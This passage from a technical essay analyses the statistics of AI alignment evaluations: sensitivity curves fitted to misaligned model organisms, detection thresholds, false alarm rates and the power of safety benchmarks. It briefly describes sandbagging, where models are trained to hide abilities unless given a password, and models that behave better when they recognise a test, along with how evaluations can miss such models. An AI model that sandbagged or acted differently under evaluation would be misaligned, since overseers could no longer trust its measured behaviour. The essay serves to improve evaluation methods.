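and a computer adjusts the four parameters until the total over all levels is as large as possible. At the zero level alone, one report in 40 runs has a probability proportional to α·(1 − α)³⁹, which is greatest at α = 1/40. The other levels pull on the estimate too, but here they barely move it.

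The best fit has α = 2.5%, λ = 9.1%, m = 4.3% and b = 2.4. The curve fits these points more closely than it would fit real data, because with 40 runs a count in the middle of the curve typically varies by about three either way. Wichmann and Hill say that a suspiciously good fit may mean someone has removed awkward data points.

The parameters are much less certain than the fit suggests. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of 3.3% to 5.5% for the location, 1.2 to 3.6 for the slope and roughly 0 to 18% for the miss rate. One report in 40 is compatible with a false alarm rate anywhere from below 0.1% to 13%. Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function II*, advise against relying on such approximations for small data sets. They prefer the bootstrap, which simulates thousands of data sets from the fitted curve, refits the curve to each one, and uses the spread of the results as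 the uncertainty.

### Why the floor and the ceiling need their own parameters

Fixing α and λ at zero and estimating only the location and slope can distort the fit. In the example, the points level off at 90%, but a curve with λ = 0 has to climb towards 100%, so the fitted curve becomes shallower. The slope drops from 2.4 to 1.6 and the location moves from 4.3% to 5.1%. Because the evaluation missed some blatant cases, the new curve overstates how well it detects faint ones. At an intensity of 2%, the curve gives a detection probability of 20%, although the evaluation reported only 15% of those models.

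Fixing α at zero is even worse, because the single false alarm then has a probability of zero and no values of the other parameters can fit the data.

Even one miss can distort the fit this way. Wichmann and Hill describe an observer in a visual detection task who is one trial short of finishing six blocks of 50, with a perfect score so far in the final and easiest block. If the observer blinks on the last trial and guesses wrong, the score for that block drops from 100% to 98%, and the fitted slope falls from 1.045 to 0.560 when λ is fixed at zero. The slope barely changes when λ is free to vary. A miss can have this much influence because it adds log(1 − D) to the log-likelihood. That term is hugely negative when the curve predicts a detection with near certainty, so one miss outweighs many ordinary points.

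Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem. In their simulations, as the number of trials grew, the error from fixing λ stayed about the same size while the confidence intervals narrowed around the wrong value. *Fitting the psychometric function* makes the same criticism of fixed parameters in general, noting that researchers often set them to a default without checking it.

Still, evaluators shouldn't copy the psychologists' settings. Wichmann and Hill restrict the lapse rate λ to between 0 and 0.06 because they expect a trained observer to miss no more than 6% of obvious stimuli. *Repeatability of Foveal Sensitivity Measured Using Adaptive Optics Microperimetry*, a study of eyesight, limits the false positive rate to 5% and the lapse rate to 1%. In both cases, the researchers estimate the floor and ceiling only to avoid bias in the location and slope. For an alignment evaluation, the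 floor and ceiling are among the most important results. Evaluators have no grounds to assume in advance that an evaluation catches at least 94% of badly misaligned models, and capping λ at 0.06 would have hidden the 9% miss rate in the example.

When a curve has a low ceiling, the observed rate may never reach the level that defines the threshold. This happened in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), in which Dong, Hu and colleagues asked 44 open language models whether using a tool was a good idea in a given situation, and scored each question by how much the tool would help. They fitted a logistic curve with a slope and a crossing point, the score at which the model says yes half the time, but no separate floor or ceiling. In 9 of the 21 models with the best-determined curves, the share of yes answers never reached one half at any score. The crossing points for those models came only from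 the fitted curve, so Dong and colleagues use only the crossing point's sign and its rank among models. An evaluation that catches only 40% of even the worst model organisms would have the same problem with any threshold set at 50% or more.

The exact formula for F matters less, at least in the middle of the curve. Wichmann and Hill compared four common S-shapes and found them practically indistinguishable by eye. The choice of shape had little effect on the uncertainty of the halfway point, but in small data sets it could change the width of the confidence interval for the point one fifth of the way up by nearly a factor of two. For the lower part of the curve, it is therefore worth fitting several shapes to see whether the answer changes.

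### Where to place the intensity levels

Placing some model organisms well above the location helps to estimate the location itself. Wichmann and Hill simulated seven ways of placing six levels, with between 120 and 960 trials in total. The two arrangements with no level at which the observer was right at least 95% of the time gave the most uncertain estimates, with more than twice the uncertainty of the best arrangement on average. The best two had half their levels at 90% correct or above. High levels constrain the estimate of the ceiling, which the fit needs in order to locate the halfway point.

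The observers chose between two options and scored 50% by guessing, so 95% correct is about nine tenths of the way from the curve's floor to its ceiling. In the worked example, the binomial formula gives an intensity of about 8% for that point. A reasonable plan would test one or two intensities below the expected halfway point, one near it, and two or three well above it.

The top levels also have to be high enough. The documentation of the Palamedes Toolbox, a software package for fitting these curves, shows a fit that went wrong because λ was free to vary and the data contained almost no information about it, which it describes as a common mistake. A related error is to read λ directly off the strongest level tested. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* points out that mistakes on the easiest stimuli may only mean that the range was too short, and that a stronger stimulus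 would have removed them. In the invented data, the observed share rises only from 87.5% to 90% when the intensity doubles from 16% to 32%, which makes a real ceiling plausible. If the highest level had been 8%, nobody could have told a ceiling at 75% from a curve that was still climbing.

Zero has to be one of the levels for a similar reason. Without it, the estimate of α depends on the lowest positive level, where real detections and false alarms look the same. In the example, 15% of the models at 2% intensity triggered a report. That is evidence of detection if the evaluation's false alarm rate is 1.5%, but not if it is 15%. Laboratory experiments measure the false alarm rate with catch trials, which have no stimulus. In *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, for instance, the response rate on catch trials directly sets the floor of the fitted curve.

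However, a model given a zero dose can still have an intensity above zero. Domingues and colleagues publish the misalignment rates of their unmodified models because these rates vary by behaviour and some leave less room for an increase. Suppose the controls in the worked example were sycophantic in 1% of their responses. The evaluation would report 6.9% of the controls, and the researchers would record a false alarm rate more than four times too high. They should measure x on the controls too, plot them at the measured value, and extrapolate the fit the short distance to zero.

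How to divide the runs among the levels depends on which parameter matters most. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ALINE*, trained a neural network to choose the next stimulus in a simulated perception experiment. To estimate location and slope, it chose stimuli near the threshold. To estimate the guess and lapse rates, it chose stimuli at the extremes, where a mistake is more likely to be a lapse than a failure to perceive. An established method that targeted all four parameters at once estimated the guess and lapse rates less well, because location and slope were easier to learn and dominated its choices. Spreading runs evenly has some of the same weakness. If the false alarm rate decides whether anyone can act on a report, 40 controls are too few, and it is usually easy to run more.

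### The formula or the experiment

The binomial curve is easy to compute. It needs n, k and the judge's two error rates, which the evaluator can estimate from hand-labelled responses, but the labelled set has to be fairly large. With 500 harmless responses and a true false positive rate of 2%, the estimate is accurate to about 1.2 percentage points either way, and the table above shows how much the curve moves when f changes by three. Gupta and colleagues checked their judge against human scores on 40 transcripts and found a correlation of 0.86. That supports the judge's ranking of transcripts, but a correlation can't replace s and f in the formula.

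The experiment in the invented example needed 200 model organisms and 40 controls. Fine-tuning that many variants of a frontier model would be expensive, as *Calibrating alignment evals* concedes. Researchers can save money by training fewer organisms and running the evaluation several times on each, but ten runs on each of four organisms give much less information about how the evaluation would perform on a new organism than one run on each of 40.

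The experiment is expensive, but it provides information that the formula can't. In the invented data, the two curves agree fairly well up to 4% and then diverge. The formula predicts that the evaluation catches practically every model at 16%, but in the experiment it misses one in eight. The formula implies that any sufficiently sycophantic model gets caught, because flags keep accumulating as x rises. It can't represent a model organism that behaves perfectly on the evaluation's prompts. If a tenth of the organisms were like that, the formula's predictions for the positive levels would change to 16%, 43%, 81%, 90% and 90%, all close enough to the observed shares for chance to explain the differences.

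If every model instead recognised the evaluation some of the time and flattered only half as often during it as elsewhere, the ceiling would stay at 100% and the curve would stretch to the right by a factor of two. Detection at a true intensity of 10% would drop from 96.5% to 62.3%, the formula's value for 5%. A late rise therefore suggests that all the models misbehave less under test, whereas a low ceiling suggests that some escape detection entirely. A judge with a lower hit rate than expected would also produce a late rise.

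An intermediate experiment needs only two models, one sycophantic and one clean. Researchers can mix saved responses from the two in any proportion, as described earlier, and draw thousands of artificial evaluations at each intensity. This tests the independence assumption and the judge on real text. But all the sycophancy comes from a single organism, so the result can't be used to estimate how many others would escape detection. It makes sense to compute the binomial curve first, use it to choose the intensity levels, and place most of the model organisms at the top of the range, where the formula is most likely to be too optimistic.

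## What is the smallest misalignment an evaluation can detect?

*Calibrating alignment evals* proposes using the x-intercept of the sensitivity curve as the detection threshold. If an evaluation raises false alarms, its curve never reaches zero, so it has no x-intercept. If it raises none, the curve starts at zero and the intercept is 0%, no matter how few responses the evaluation collects.

A researcher could draw a straight line through some of the measured points and extend it down to the axis, but the result depends on which points they choose. In the example, a line through the detection probabilities at intensities of 2% and 5% crosses the axis at 0.8%. A line through those at 5% and 10%, which lie in the range the post suggests, crosses at −4%.

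The curve rises smoothly, with no natural cutoff between undetectable and detectable misbehaviour, so evaluators have to choose what detection probability is good enough. A common choice is 80%. The minimum detectable misalignment is then the smallest intensity x at which D(x) reaches 80%, for a stated false alarm rate α. In the worked example, it is about 6.6% at α = 1.5%.

The threshold means little without both α and the detection probability. Lowering the cut-off from six flags to five reduces the threshold to 5.3% but raises the false alarm rate to 5.1%. With the cut-off at six, the detection probability reaches 50% at an intensity of 4.1%, 90% at 8.0%, 95% at 9.3% and 99% at 12%.

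For a fitted curve of the kind described earlier, the threshold follows from the four parameters:

x = m·[(0.8 − α) / (0.2 − λ)]^(1/b).

For the curve fitted to the invented data, this gives a threshold of about 9.7%. The binomial formula gives 6.6%, and the difference comes mainly from the 9.1% miss rate. If the miss rate λ is 20% or more, the curve never reaches 80%, so the evaluation has no 80% detection threshold.

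### Is 80% enough?

The 80% figure comes from experiment planning and has no special meaning for safety. One way to judge it is by how much a negative result should change an auditor's mind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the strength of evidence by how much more likely a result is under one hypothesis than under another. For a negative result, this ratio is (1 − D(x)) / (1 − α). At the threshold in the worked example it is 0.2 / 0.985, so a negative result divides the odds that the model's intensity is 6.6% rather than zero by about five.

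Kaur also derives how strong the evidence should be from how bad each of the two possible mistakes is. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. To justify release, a negative result has to reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 100. In the example this requires a detection probability of about 99%, so the regulator should use 12% as the threshold.

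### Currie's two limits

Chemists also had to agree on what "detection limit" meant. NIST's *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination* describes how the chemist Lloyd Currie applied eight published definitions to the same measurement, a ten-minute count of a weak radioactive source. The largest resulting limit was nearly 1,000 times the smallest. In a 1968 paper, Currie separated two quantities that many of these definitions had confused.

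Currie's critical level is the reading above which a chemist reports that a substance is present. The chemist sets it from the readings of a blank sample, so that a blank rarely produces a reading above it. The detection limit is the smallest true amount of the substance that will usually produce a reading above the critical level. A chemist uses the critical level to interpret a single result and the detection limit to judge, before running the procedure, what it can detect.

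In the worked example, the critical level is the cut-off of six flags, and the detection limit is an intensity of 6.6%. Six flags in 100 responses correspond to an estimated intensity of (0.06 − 0.02) / 0.88, or 4.5%, but the evaluation misses a model with exactly that intensity 44% of the time. An evaluator could easily mistake the critical level for the detection limit and wrongly claim that the evaluation detects sycophancy from 4.5% upwards.

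Currie gave formulas for normally distributed readings, with a 5% risk of each kind of error. If the blank's readings vary with a standard deviation of σ around a well-known average, the critical level is 1.64σ above that average and the detection limit is 3.29σ above it. If the chemist has to measure a blank alongside each sample, these thresholds rise to 2.33σ and 4.65σ, because the blank's reading is uncertain too. They rise by the same proportion, about 40%, for an evaluator who doesn't know the judge's false positive rate and has to run a zero-dose control with the same number of responses.

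Currie (1995), in *Nomenclature in Evaluation of Analytical Methods Including Detection and Quantification Capabilities*, describes the simplest chemical instrument by a straight line, in which the average signal equals the blank plus the slope times the amount of substance. The judge's flag rate q(x) = f + (s − f)·x has the same form, with the false positive rate f as the blank and s − f as the slope. Chemists call the slope a method's "sensitivity", while in medicine the word means the share of patients with a disease who test positive. Currie advises chemists not to use "sensitivity" for the ability to detect small amounts.

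His 1968 paper also defined a third level, the determination limit, above which a procedure can measure an amount as well as detect it. The usual requirement is a standard error of no more than 10% of the amount. The worked example meets this requirement only when the intensity reaches about 57%. At the detection threshold of 6.6%, the standard error of the estimated intensity is about 3 percentage points, nearly half the value. Between these two levels, the evaluation can detect sycophancy but can't measure its intensity precisely enough to meet the 10% requirement.

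### Confidence in the threshold

A threshold from an experiment is an estimate. In the fit to the invented data, the 95% interval for the miss rate λ ran from roughly 0 to 18%. With the other parameters held fixed, varying λ across this interval moves the threshold from 7.6% to almost 20%. An evaluator who reports only the best estimate of 9.7% hides most of its uncertainty.

Inspectors of metal parts build this uncertainty into their definition. They estimate the flaw size that an inspection finds with 90% probability, then report the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for that size, which they call the 90/95 flaw size. An engineer who designs a part to survive any smaller flaw has some protection against both a missed flaw and an experiment that by chance made the inspection look too sensitive. Testing more flaws brings the reported size down towards the true one, which gives inspectors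 an incentive to run larger experiments.

An alignment evaluation could use the same rule, but the invented data show that it is hard to meet. The best fit reaches 90% detection only at an intensity of about 29%, because its ceiling is 90.9%. The data are also compatible with a ceiling below 90%, in which case the evaluation would not reach 90% at any intensity. The evaluation therefore has no finite 90/95 threshold, even after runs on 240 models. The researchers would need more strongly sycophantic model organisms to locate the ceiling, or they could use 80/95 instead and report that they did.

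### How the threshold falls with more responses

How much an evaluator gains from collecting more responses depends mainly on the judge's false positives. Suppose first that the judge never flags a harmless response, so that one flag is enough for a report. The evaluation misses a model only if none of the n responses draws a flag, which gives

D(x) = 1 − (1 − s·x)ⁿ.

Setting this to 0.8 and solving for x gives the threshold:

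x = (1 − 0.2^(1/n)) / s.

The detection threshold is about 1.8% for n = 100 and s = 0.9. When n is large, the threshold is close to 1.6 / (n·s), so collecting ten times as many responses lowers it by a factor of ten.

False positives slow this improvement. A model without sycophancy gets n·f flags on average, and the number varies from run to run by roughly √(n·f·(1 − f)). Sycophancy of intensity x adds n·(s − f)·x flags. The extra flags grow in proportion to n and the chance variation in proportion to √n, so the smallest x that stands out from the variation shrinks only as 1/√n. For large n the threshold is approximately

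x ≈ (z₁ + z₂)·√(f·(1 − f) / n) / (s − f).

Here z₁ depends on the false alarm rate (2.05 for 2%) and z₂ on the detection probability (0.84 for 80%). If the risks of a false alarm and a miss are both 5%, each z is 1.645 and they sum to Currie's 3.29. The approximation overstates sensitivity when n is small, so the table below uses the binomial formula. The cut-offs for the second judge keep the false alarm rate at 2% or below.

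| Responses n | Threshold with f = 0, one flag enough | Threshold with f = 2% | Cut-off k with f = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8% | 6.6% | 6 |
| 1,000 | 0.18% | 1.8% | 31 |
| 10,000 | 0.018% | 0.48% | 230 |

With 100 responses, the judge without false positives does as well as the other judge with 1,000. When both judges have 10,000 responses, its threshold is about 27 times lower. The 2% column is also somewhat optimistic, since it assumes the evaluator knows f exactly, and collecting more responses does not reduce an error in f.

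Making the misbehaviour more frequent during the test can lower the detection threshold more than collecting more responses. If better prompts triple the rate at which a sycophantic model flatters, without changing how often the judge flags a clean model, the threshold falls to a third of its original value. Tripling the number of responses lowers it only to somewhat more than half when the judge makes false positives. An evaluator who uses such prompts has to know how the rate of flattery under them relates to the rate in ordinary use, because the threshold refers to the rate in ordinary use.

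### Looking for several behaviours at once

Most audits look for more than one behaviour. Suppose the evaluator runs ten evaluations like the one in the example, each for a different misbehaviour. A model with none of these misbehaviours has a 1.5% chance of causing a false alarm on each evaluation, and a 14% chance of causing at least one if the evaluations are independent. To bring the overall false alarm rate back to 1.5% or less, the evaluator has to raise every cut-off from six flags to eight, which increases each detection threshold from 6.6% to 9.2%.

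Surveyors face the same problem when they check measurements for gross errors. In the 1960s, Willem Baarda introduced the minimal detectable bias, the smallest measurement error that a test detects with a chosen probability at a chosen false alarm rate. The minimum detectable misalignment is defined the same way. *Minimal Detectable and Identifiable Biases for Quality Control* (2018) adds that an error must be larger for a test to identify which measurement is wrong than to detect that something is wrong. A test can correctly detect an error but attribute it to the wrong measurement.

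An audit can detect a problem but misidentify it. For example, a judge for deception may flag a flattering answer because it contains a false compliment, leading the auditor to label the problem deception instead of flattery. Counting this as a success gives a lower detection threshold than counting only correct diagnoses, so evaluators have to say whether their threshold is for noticing a problem or identifying it.

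### What a clean result rules out

The true flag rate may be above zero even when an evaluation produces no flags. If each response has probability q of being flagged, the chance of no flags in n responses is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives the largest plausible flag rate, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. If an evaluation flags none of 100 responses, the flag rate is therefore at most about 3%, with 95% confidence.

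According to NIST, Currie reached the same number in 1972 by calculating that a radiation detector with no background needs a source that produces 3.00 counts on average to register at least one with 95% probability. This is the detection limit when one flag is enough for a detection. The rule of three applies the same calculation in reverse, so the highest rate that a clean result leaves open is the rate at which the evaluation would have produced at least one flag 95% of the time.

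Dividing the bound on the flag rate by the judge's hit rate, s, gives a bound on x. For 100 responses, the bound on x is 3.3% if s = 0.9 and 5% if s = 0.6. A run rarely ends with no flags if the judge has false positives. In the worked example, a model with no sycophancy gets no flags in only 13% of runs.

### Comparing two models

Developers often want to know whether a new model is safer than the previous one, which is harder to tell than whether a single model exceeds some rate of misaligned behavior. Researchers who compare two groups calculate a minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that a study can detect with a stated probability. They call this probability the study's power and usually aim for 80%.

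In the worked example, the evaluation detects a model with 10% sycophancy 96.5% of the time. Suppose a developer halves the sycophancy to 5% and evaluates both versions on 100 responses each. A one-sided test at the 5% significance level would detect the improvement only about 30% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 500 responses from each version. The comparison is harder than detecting sycophancy in the original model because both flag counts vary by chance and the difference between the versions is only half the original model's sycophancy rate.

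Kaur calculated the power of eight published safety suites to detect a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. It ranged from 14.9% to 59.3%. Reaching 80% power would take 3,679 prompts per model in a one-sided test, or 4,670 in a two-sided one. The table shows four of the suites. Its last three columns are for a single model and assume that every prompt is equally likely to produce a harmful response.

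| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a halving from 1% | Chance of a clean result at a 1% rate | Chance of a clean result at a 0.1% rate | 95% bound after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 8.1% | 77.9% | 1.2% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 1.8% | 67.0% | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 0.5% | 59.4% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% | under 0.1% | 12.2% | 0.14% |

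These are calculations from the number of prompts and an assumed harm rate, not measurements of how well the suites work. XSTest and SafetyBench, the suites at the ends of the range, are not designed to elicit harm. XSTest uses safe prompts to check for needless refusals, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about safety. Their power figures show only what a harm evaluation of the same size could detect. AdvBench and HarmBench consist of harmful requests, so their figures apply more directly.

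A model with a 1% harm rate would almost always give at least one harmful response to AdvBench's 520 prompts. Only 299 prompts are needed to keep the chance of seeing none below 5%, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. A laboratory that observes no harmful responses on AdvBench can reasonably claim a rate below 0.57% on prompts of that kind. But AdvBench would usually miss a drop from 1% to 0.5%, so a laboratory can't use it to show such a reduction.

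Both tasks become difficult for rarer harms. A model that gives a harmful response once in 1,000 prompts would give none on AdvBench's 520 prompts 59% of the time. Kaur also calculates how strongly a clean result on those prompts favors one rate over another. It is about 14 times as likely for a model with a 0.5% rate as for one with a 1% rate, but only 1.3 times as likely for a rate of 0.05% as for 0.1%.

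Running both models on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts a comparison needs. That number depends on how often the two models give different results on the same prompt, which is rare if they mostly fail on the same ones. In the best case, where the improved model fails only on prompts the old one also failed, detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power would take about 1,300 shared prompts, instead of 3,679 for each model.

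### Published minimum effects

Some researchers already report the smallest effect their experiments could detect. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for attributes that change a model's decisions about job candidates, loans or university places without appearing in its stated reasons. They gave a model two versions of an application that differed in one attribute, such as the applicant's gender, and compared the approval rates. They calculate that, at 80% power, a single test on 200 pairs can detect a difference of 8.9 percentage points, and one on 800 pairs a difference of 4.4. Quadrupling the number of pairs halves the smallest detectable difference, as the 1/√n rule predicts.

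Arcuschin and colleagues tested between 30 and 190 attributes on a typical model and tightened the significance level to limit false alarms across all of them. The smallest detectable effect with 1,600 pairs rises from 3.1 to 4.6 points when the level is 0.1% instead of 5%. The biases they found averaged only 3.4 points.

An effect smaller than the minimum detectable effect can still reach significance, but the chance is below 80%. The calculation also assumes that the decision changes in 20% of pairs, while the observed share was between 5% and 20%. At 5%, the minimum would be half as large. Even so, the experiment probably missed other biases about as large as those it found.

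In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) compared how often models gave harmful answers under different conditions. With 313 prompts, they could detect differences of 6 to 10 points. They treat their negative results as limits on the size of an effect, not as evidence that there is none. They estimate that 830 prompts would give 80% power to detect a 6-point difference.

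Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) also used a 10-point threshold in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study led by the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging is when a model hides what it can do during an evaluation. They trained models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. A model counted as sandbagging only if it scored at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one task and the difference was statistically significant with 100 samples.

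This is a rule for admitting models to the experiment, not a detection threshold. It ensures that the hidden ability exists. Because the experiment included no model with a smaller gap, its results can't show where detection would begin to fail as sandbagging becomes milder. The benign models could lose up to five points compared with the models they were made from. Most of the difficult cases for a sensitivity curve would lie between these two limits.

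### A million conversations

A low rate can still produce many incidents when many people use a model. The table gives the expected number of bad conversations in a million at several rates from the preceding examples, assuming each conversation is as likely to show the behaviour as a response in the evaluation.

| Result or threshold | Rate | Bad conversations in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example, 80% threshold | 6.6% | 66,000 |
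| Same evaluation with f = 0 and a single flag, 80% threshold | 1.8% | 18,000 |
| Clean result on 520 prompts, 95% bound | 0.57% | 5,700 |
| Clean result on 2,100 prompts, 95% bound | 0.14% | 1,400 |

The last two rows are upper limits on the rate of flagged behaviour, and the true rate may be far lower, even zero. If the judge catches only 60% of harmful responses, the limits rise to about 9,500 and 2,400. The first row gives less assurance than an upper limit, because a model that flatters users in 66,000 conversations would still pass the evaluation one time in five.

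To show with 95% confidence that a model misbehaves in no more than ten conversations in a million, an evaluator would need about 300,000 responses with no flags and a judge that never misses misbehavior. If the judge has a 2% false positive rate, the lowest rate of misbehavior that a million responses would detect 80% of the time is about 0.05%, or 500 conversations in a million. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the upper limit for a practical benchmark and concludes that below a certain rate, a larger set of passive prompts won't help. If a model could have either of two harm rates, one twice the other, and the higher is below about 14 in a million, a clean result on 100,000 prompts would cut the odds of the higher rate by less than half.

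Kaur proposes instead a search that adapts to the model's answers. In an illustrative calculation, such a search finds harm in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One search that finds no harm then provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless responses would for distinguishing a harm rate of 0.05% from one of 0.1%. Researchers would have to check the 90% detection rate on model organisms. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build these models but almost never publish how often their tests succeed on them.

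## What does the area under the curve say about discriminative power?

A detection threshold describes one point on the sensitivity curve. *Calibrating alignment evals* also proposes summarizing the whole curve by the area under it, which it calls "discriminative power". People who work with classifiers will probably think of the area under an ROC curve, which measures something different.

### Two areas with one name

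A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve describes an evaluation at one fixed intensity. Researchers take clean models and models that misbehave at an intensity of, say, 5%, and move the cut-off from strict to lenient. At each cut-off, they plot the share of misbehaving models the evaluation catches against the share of clean models it wrongly reports. In the worked example, the earlier cut-offs of five, six and eight flags give three points on this curve.

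The area under this ROC curve is 0.94, which is the probability that a model with 5% sycophancy receives more flags than a clean model, with ties counted as half. An evaluation with no discriminative power has an area of 0.5.

For a sensitivity curve, researchers keep the cut-off fixed and move the intensity. The area under the curve from 0 to some highest intensity X, divided by X, is the average detection probability over that range:

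A = (1/X)·∫ D(x) dx, integrated from 0 to X.

An evaluation with no power has A = α.

### The area as an average threshold

If we fix a run's random draws in advance and vary only the model's intensity, flags accumulate as the intensity rises until there are enough for the run to report the behaviour. Let T be the intensity at which this happens. T differs between runs because their random draws differ, and D(x) is the probability that T is at most x.

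A run with threshold T misses every intensity below T. Within the range from 0 to X, it therefore misses a stretch of length min(T, X), or a share min(T, X)/X of the range. The area is what remains after averaging this share over all runs:

A = 1 − E[min(T, X)] / X,

where E stands for the average. For a curve that rises from 0 to 1 within the range, A is one minus the average threshold as a fraction of X, so the area contains the same information as the average threshold. The identity survives false alarms, which are runs with T = 0, and it survives a low ceiling, because a run that never reports the behaviour counts as X.

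In the worked example, the area under the curve is 56% for intensities from 0 to 10%, which corresponds to an average threshold of 4.4%. For intensities from 0 to 50%, the area is 91% and the average threshold is 4.5%.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, use the same identity to measure capabilities. They rated 16,108 test questions from 0 to 5 on each of 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science, then plotted how often each of 15 language models succeeded at each level. Unlike sensitivity curves, these curves fall, because success becomes rarer as questions get harder. Zhou and colleagues define a model's ability as the area under its curve, partly so that others can calculate it without fitting a curve. If the curve is logistic and starts near 100%, this area equals the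 level at which the model succeeds half the time, because a logistic curve is symmetric around its halfway point. For Llama 3.1 405B in natural science, that level is 4.3.

The match is worse for weak models, whose curves start well below 100%. A logistic curve with a slope of 1 that crosses 50% at level 1 starts at 73%, and the area under it is 1.31.

Zhou and colleagues also show why a curve is better than a simple average. If they repeated the hardest 699 natural science questions 500 times, Llama's average accuracy would fall from 62% to below 40%, but its curve and its ability would stay the same. For the same reason, the area under a sensitivity curve is a better measure than the fraction of model organisms caught, which drops whenever researchers add more faint ones.

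The area can also be estimated more precisely than the threshold. In the invented experiment with 40 models at each level, joining the observed shares with straight lines gives an area of 74% over 0 to 32%, with a margin of error of about 5 points. The 80% threshold from the same data is far less certain. But the area is precise mainly because it measures how well the evaluation catches blatant sycophancy, since the two highest levels, 16% and 32%, contribute more than 60% of its weight.

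### The range and the axis

The normalised area under a sensitivity curve depends on the length of the range. Zhou and colleagues don't divide by that length, because ability in their work is a level on a fixed scale. The table gives the normalised area for the worked example, with the same judge, 100 responses and cut-off of six flags throughout.

| Highest intensity X | Linear axis from 0 | Logarithmic axis from 1% | Logarithmic axis from 0.1% |
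|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56% | 43% | 23% |
| 50% | 91% | 66% | 43% |

*Calibrating alignment evals* gives 5% to 50% as an example range, and the area over that range on a linear axis is 98%. A researcher can therefore report a discriminative power anywhere from 23% to 98% for the same evaluation.

A logarithmic axis gives the step from 1% to 2% the same width as the step from 20% to 40%. That suits misbehaviour whose plausible rates span several orders of magnitude, but the axis cannot include zero, so the researcher has to choose a lower limit as well as an upper one. In the supplement to the *Nature* version of their paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) describe a long-running dispute about scales for hidden traits, in which some psychometricians argue that any order-preserving transformation of the scale gives an equally valid model. Intensity is less arbitrary because it is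 a rate with a real zero, so 5% has a definite meaning. The researcher still has to decide how much a percentage point at the bottom of the range should count relative to one at the top.

Reporting the average threshold in percentage points removes most of the dependence on X. In the example, the average rises only from 4.4% to 4.5% when the range grows fivefold. But if some models always escape detection, the average threshold keeps growing with the range. With a miss rate of 9.1%, it grows by about 0.9 points for every 10 points added to the range.

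### False alarms

An evaluation that reports sycophancy in every model has an area of 1, the best possible score. The obvious correction subtracts what the evaluation would score from false alarms alone and rescales the rest:

corrected area = (A − α) / (1 − α).

With the correction, an evaluation that flags 30% of models at random scores 0 instead of 0.3. For an evaluation that flags every model, the correction gives 0/0, which is reasonable because the results contain no information. In the worked example, α is only 1.5%, so the correction barely changes the area.

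Perception researchers know this formula as the correction for guessing. According to the National Academies, it follows from the discarded theory of a sharp threshold. That theory predicts that hits and false alarms fall on a straight line as the observer becomes more willing to say yes, but experiments produced a bowed curve. The corrected score also changed when only the observer's willingness to say yes had changed.

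The corrected area also depends on the cut-off. Over the range 0 to 10%, it is 65% with a cut-off of five flags, 55% with six and 36% with eight, so corrected areas are comparable only between evaluations with about the same α.

### A step and a flat line

Suppose two evaluations never raise a false alarm. The first detects no misbehaving models below an intensity of 20% and all of them above it. The second detects 60% of misbehaving models at any intensity above zero, perhaps because it looks for a trace that 60% of them have in their activations. Over intensities from 0 to 50%, both evaluations have an area of 0.6 and an average threshold of 20%.

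The first evaluation would always miss a model that flatters one user in ten. The second would catch it more often than not, but would miss 40% of the models that flatter half of their users. The first has an 80% detection threshold at a flattery rate of 20%, and the second has no such threshold. Running the second evaluation again might not help, because it would again miss the models without the trace.

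Which evaluation is better depends on the models an auditor expects to test. If the misbehavior rates of misbehaving models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 50% of responses, the evaluation with the step curve catches 15% of these models and the one with the flat curve catches 60%. If they all misbehave in more than 20% of their responses, the evaluation with the step curve catches every one.

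### Separating power from the cut-off

Signal detection theory offers a way to compare evaluations with different cut-offs. It assumes that an observer receives some amount of evidence, which varies by chance, and says yes when the evidence exceeds a criterion. In an evaluation the evidence could be the number of flags, and the criterion is the cut-off. If the evidence follows a normal distribution with the same spread for clean and misbehaving models, the distance between the two averages, in units of that spread, is

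d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The hit rate here is D(x) at the chosen intensity.

Dong and colleagues give an example in which a single score doesn't distinguish discriminative power from criterion. On a benchmark that tests whether models know when to use a tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini have almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely uses the tool, even when it should, while Phi-3.5-mini uses it on most questions, including many where it shouldn't. The two models are about equally good at telling which questions need the tool, so gemma-2-9b needs to use it more often and Phi-3.5-mini less often.

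An evaluation's threshold mixes the same two things. Dong and colleagues measure the criterion as

c = −½·[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)],

which is positive for an observer reluctant to say yes. In their data, the point where a model's fitted curve crossed 50% followed c/d′ almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.999. If evaluations behave similarly, a low average threshold can come from a powerful evaluation or a lenient cut-off, and the area inherits the ambiguity.

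In the worked example at an intensity of 5%, d′ is 2.4 with a cut-off of five flags, 2.5 with six and 2.6 with eight, while the corrected detection probability falls from 76% to 62% to 31%. Although d′ varies slightly with the cut-off, it comes much closer than the detection probability to describing the evaluation independently of that choice.

Under the same assumptions, d′ determines the ROC area:

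AUC = Φ(d′/√2),

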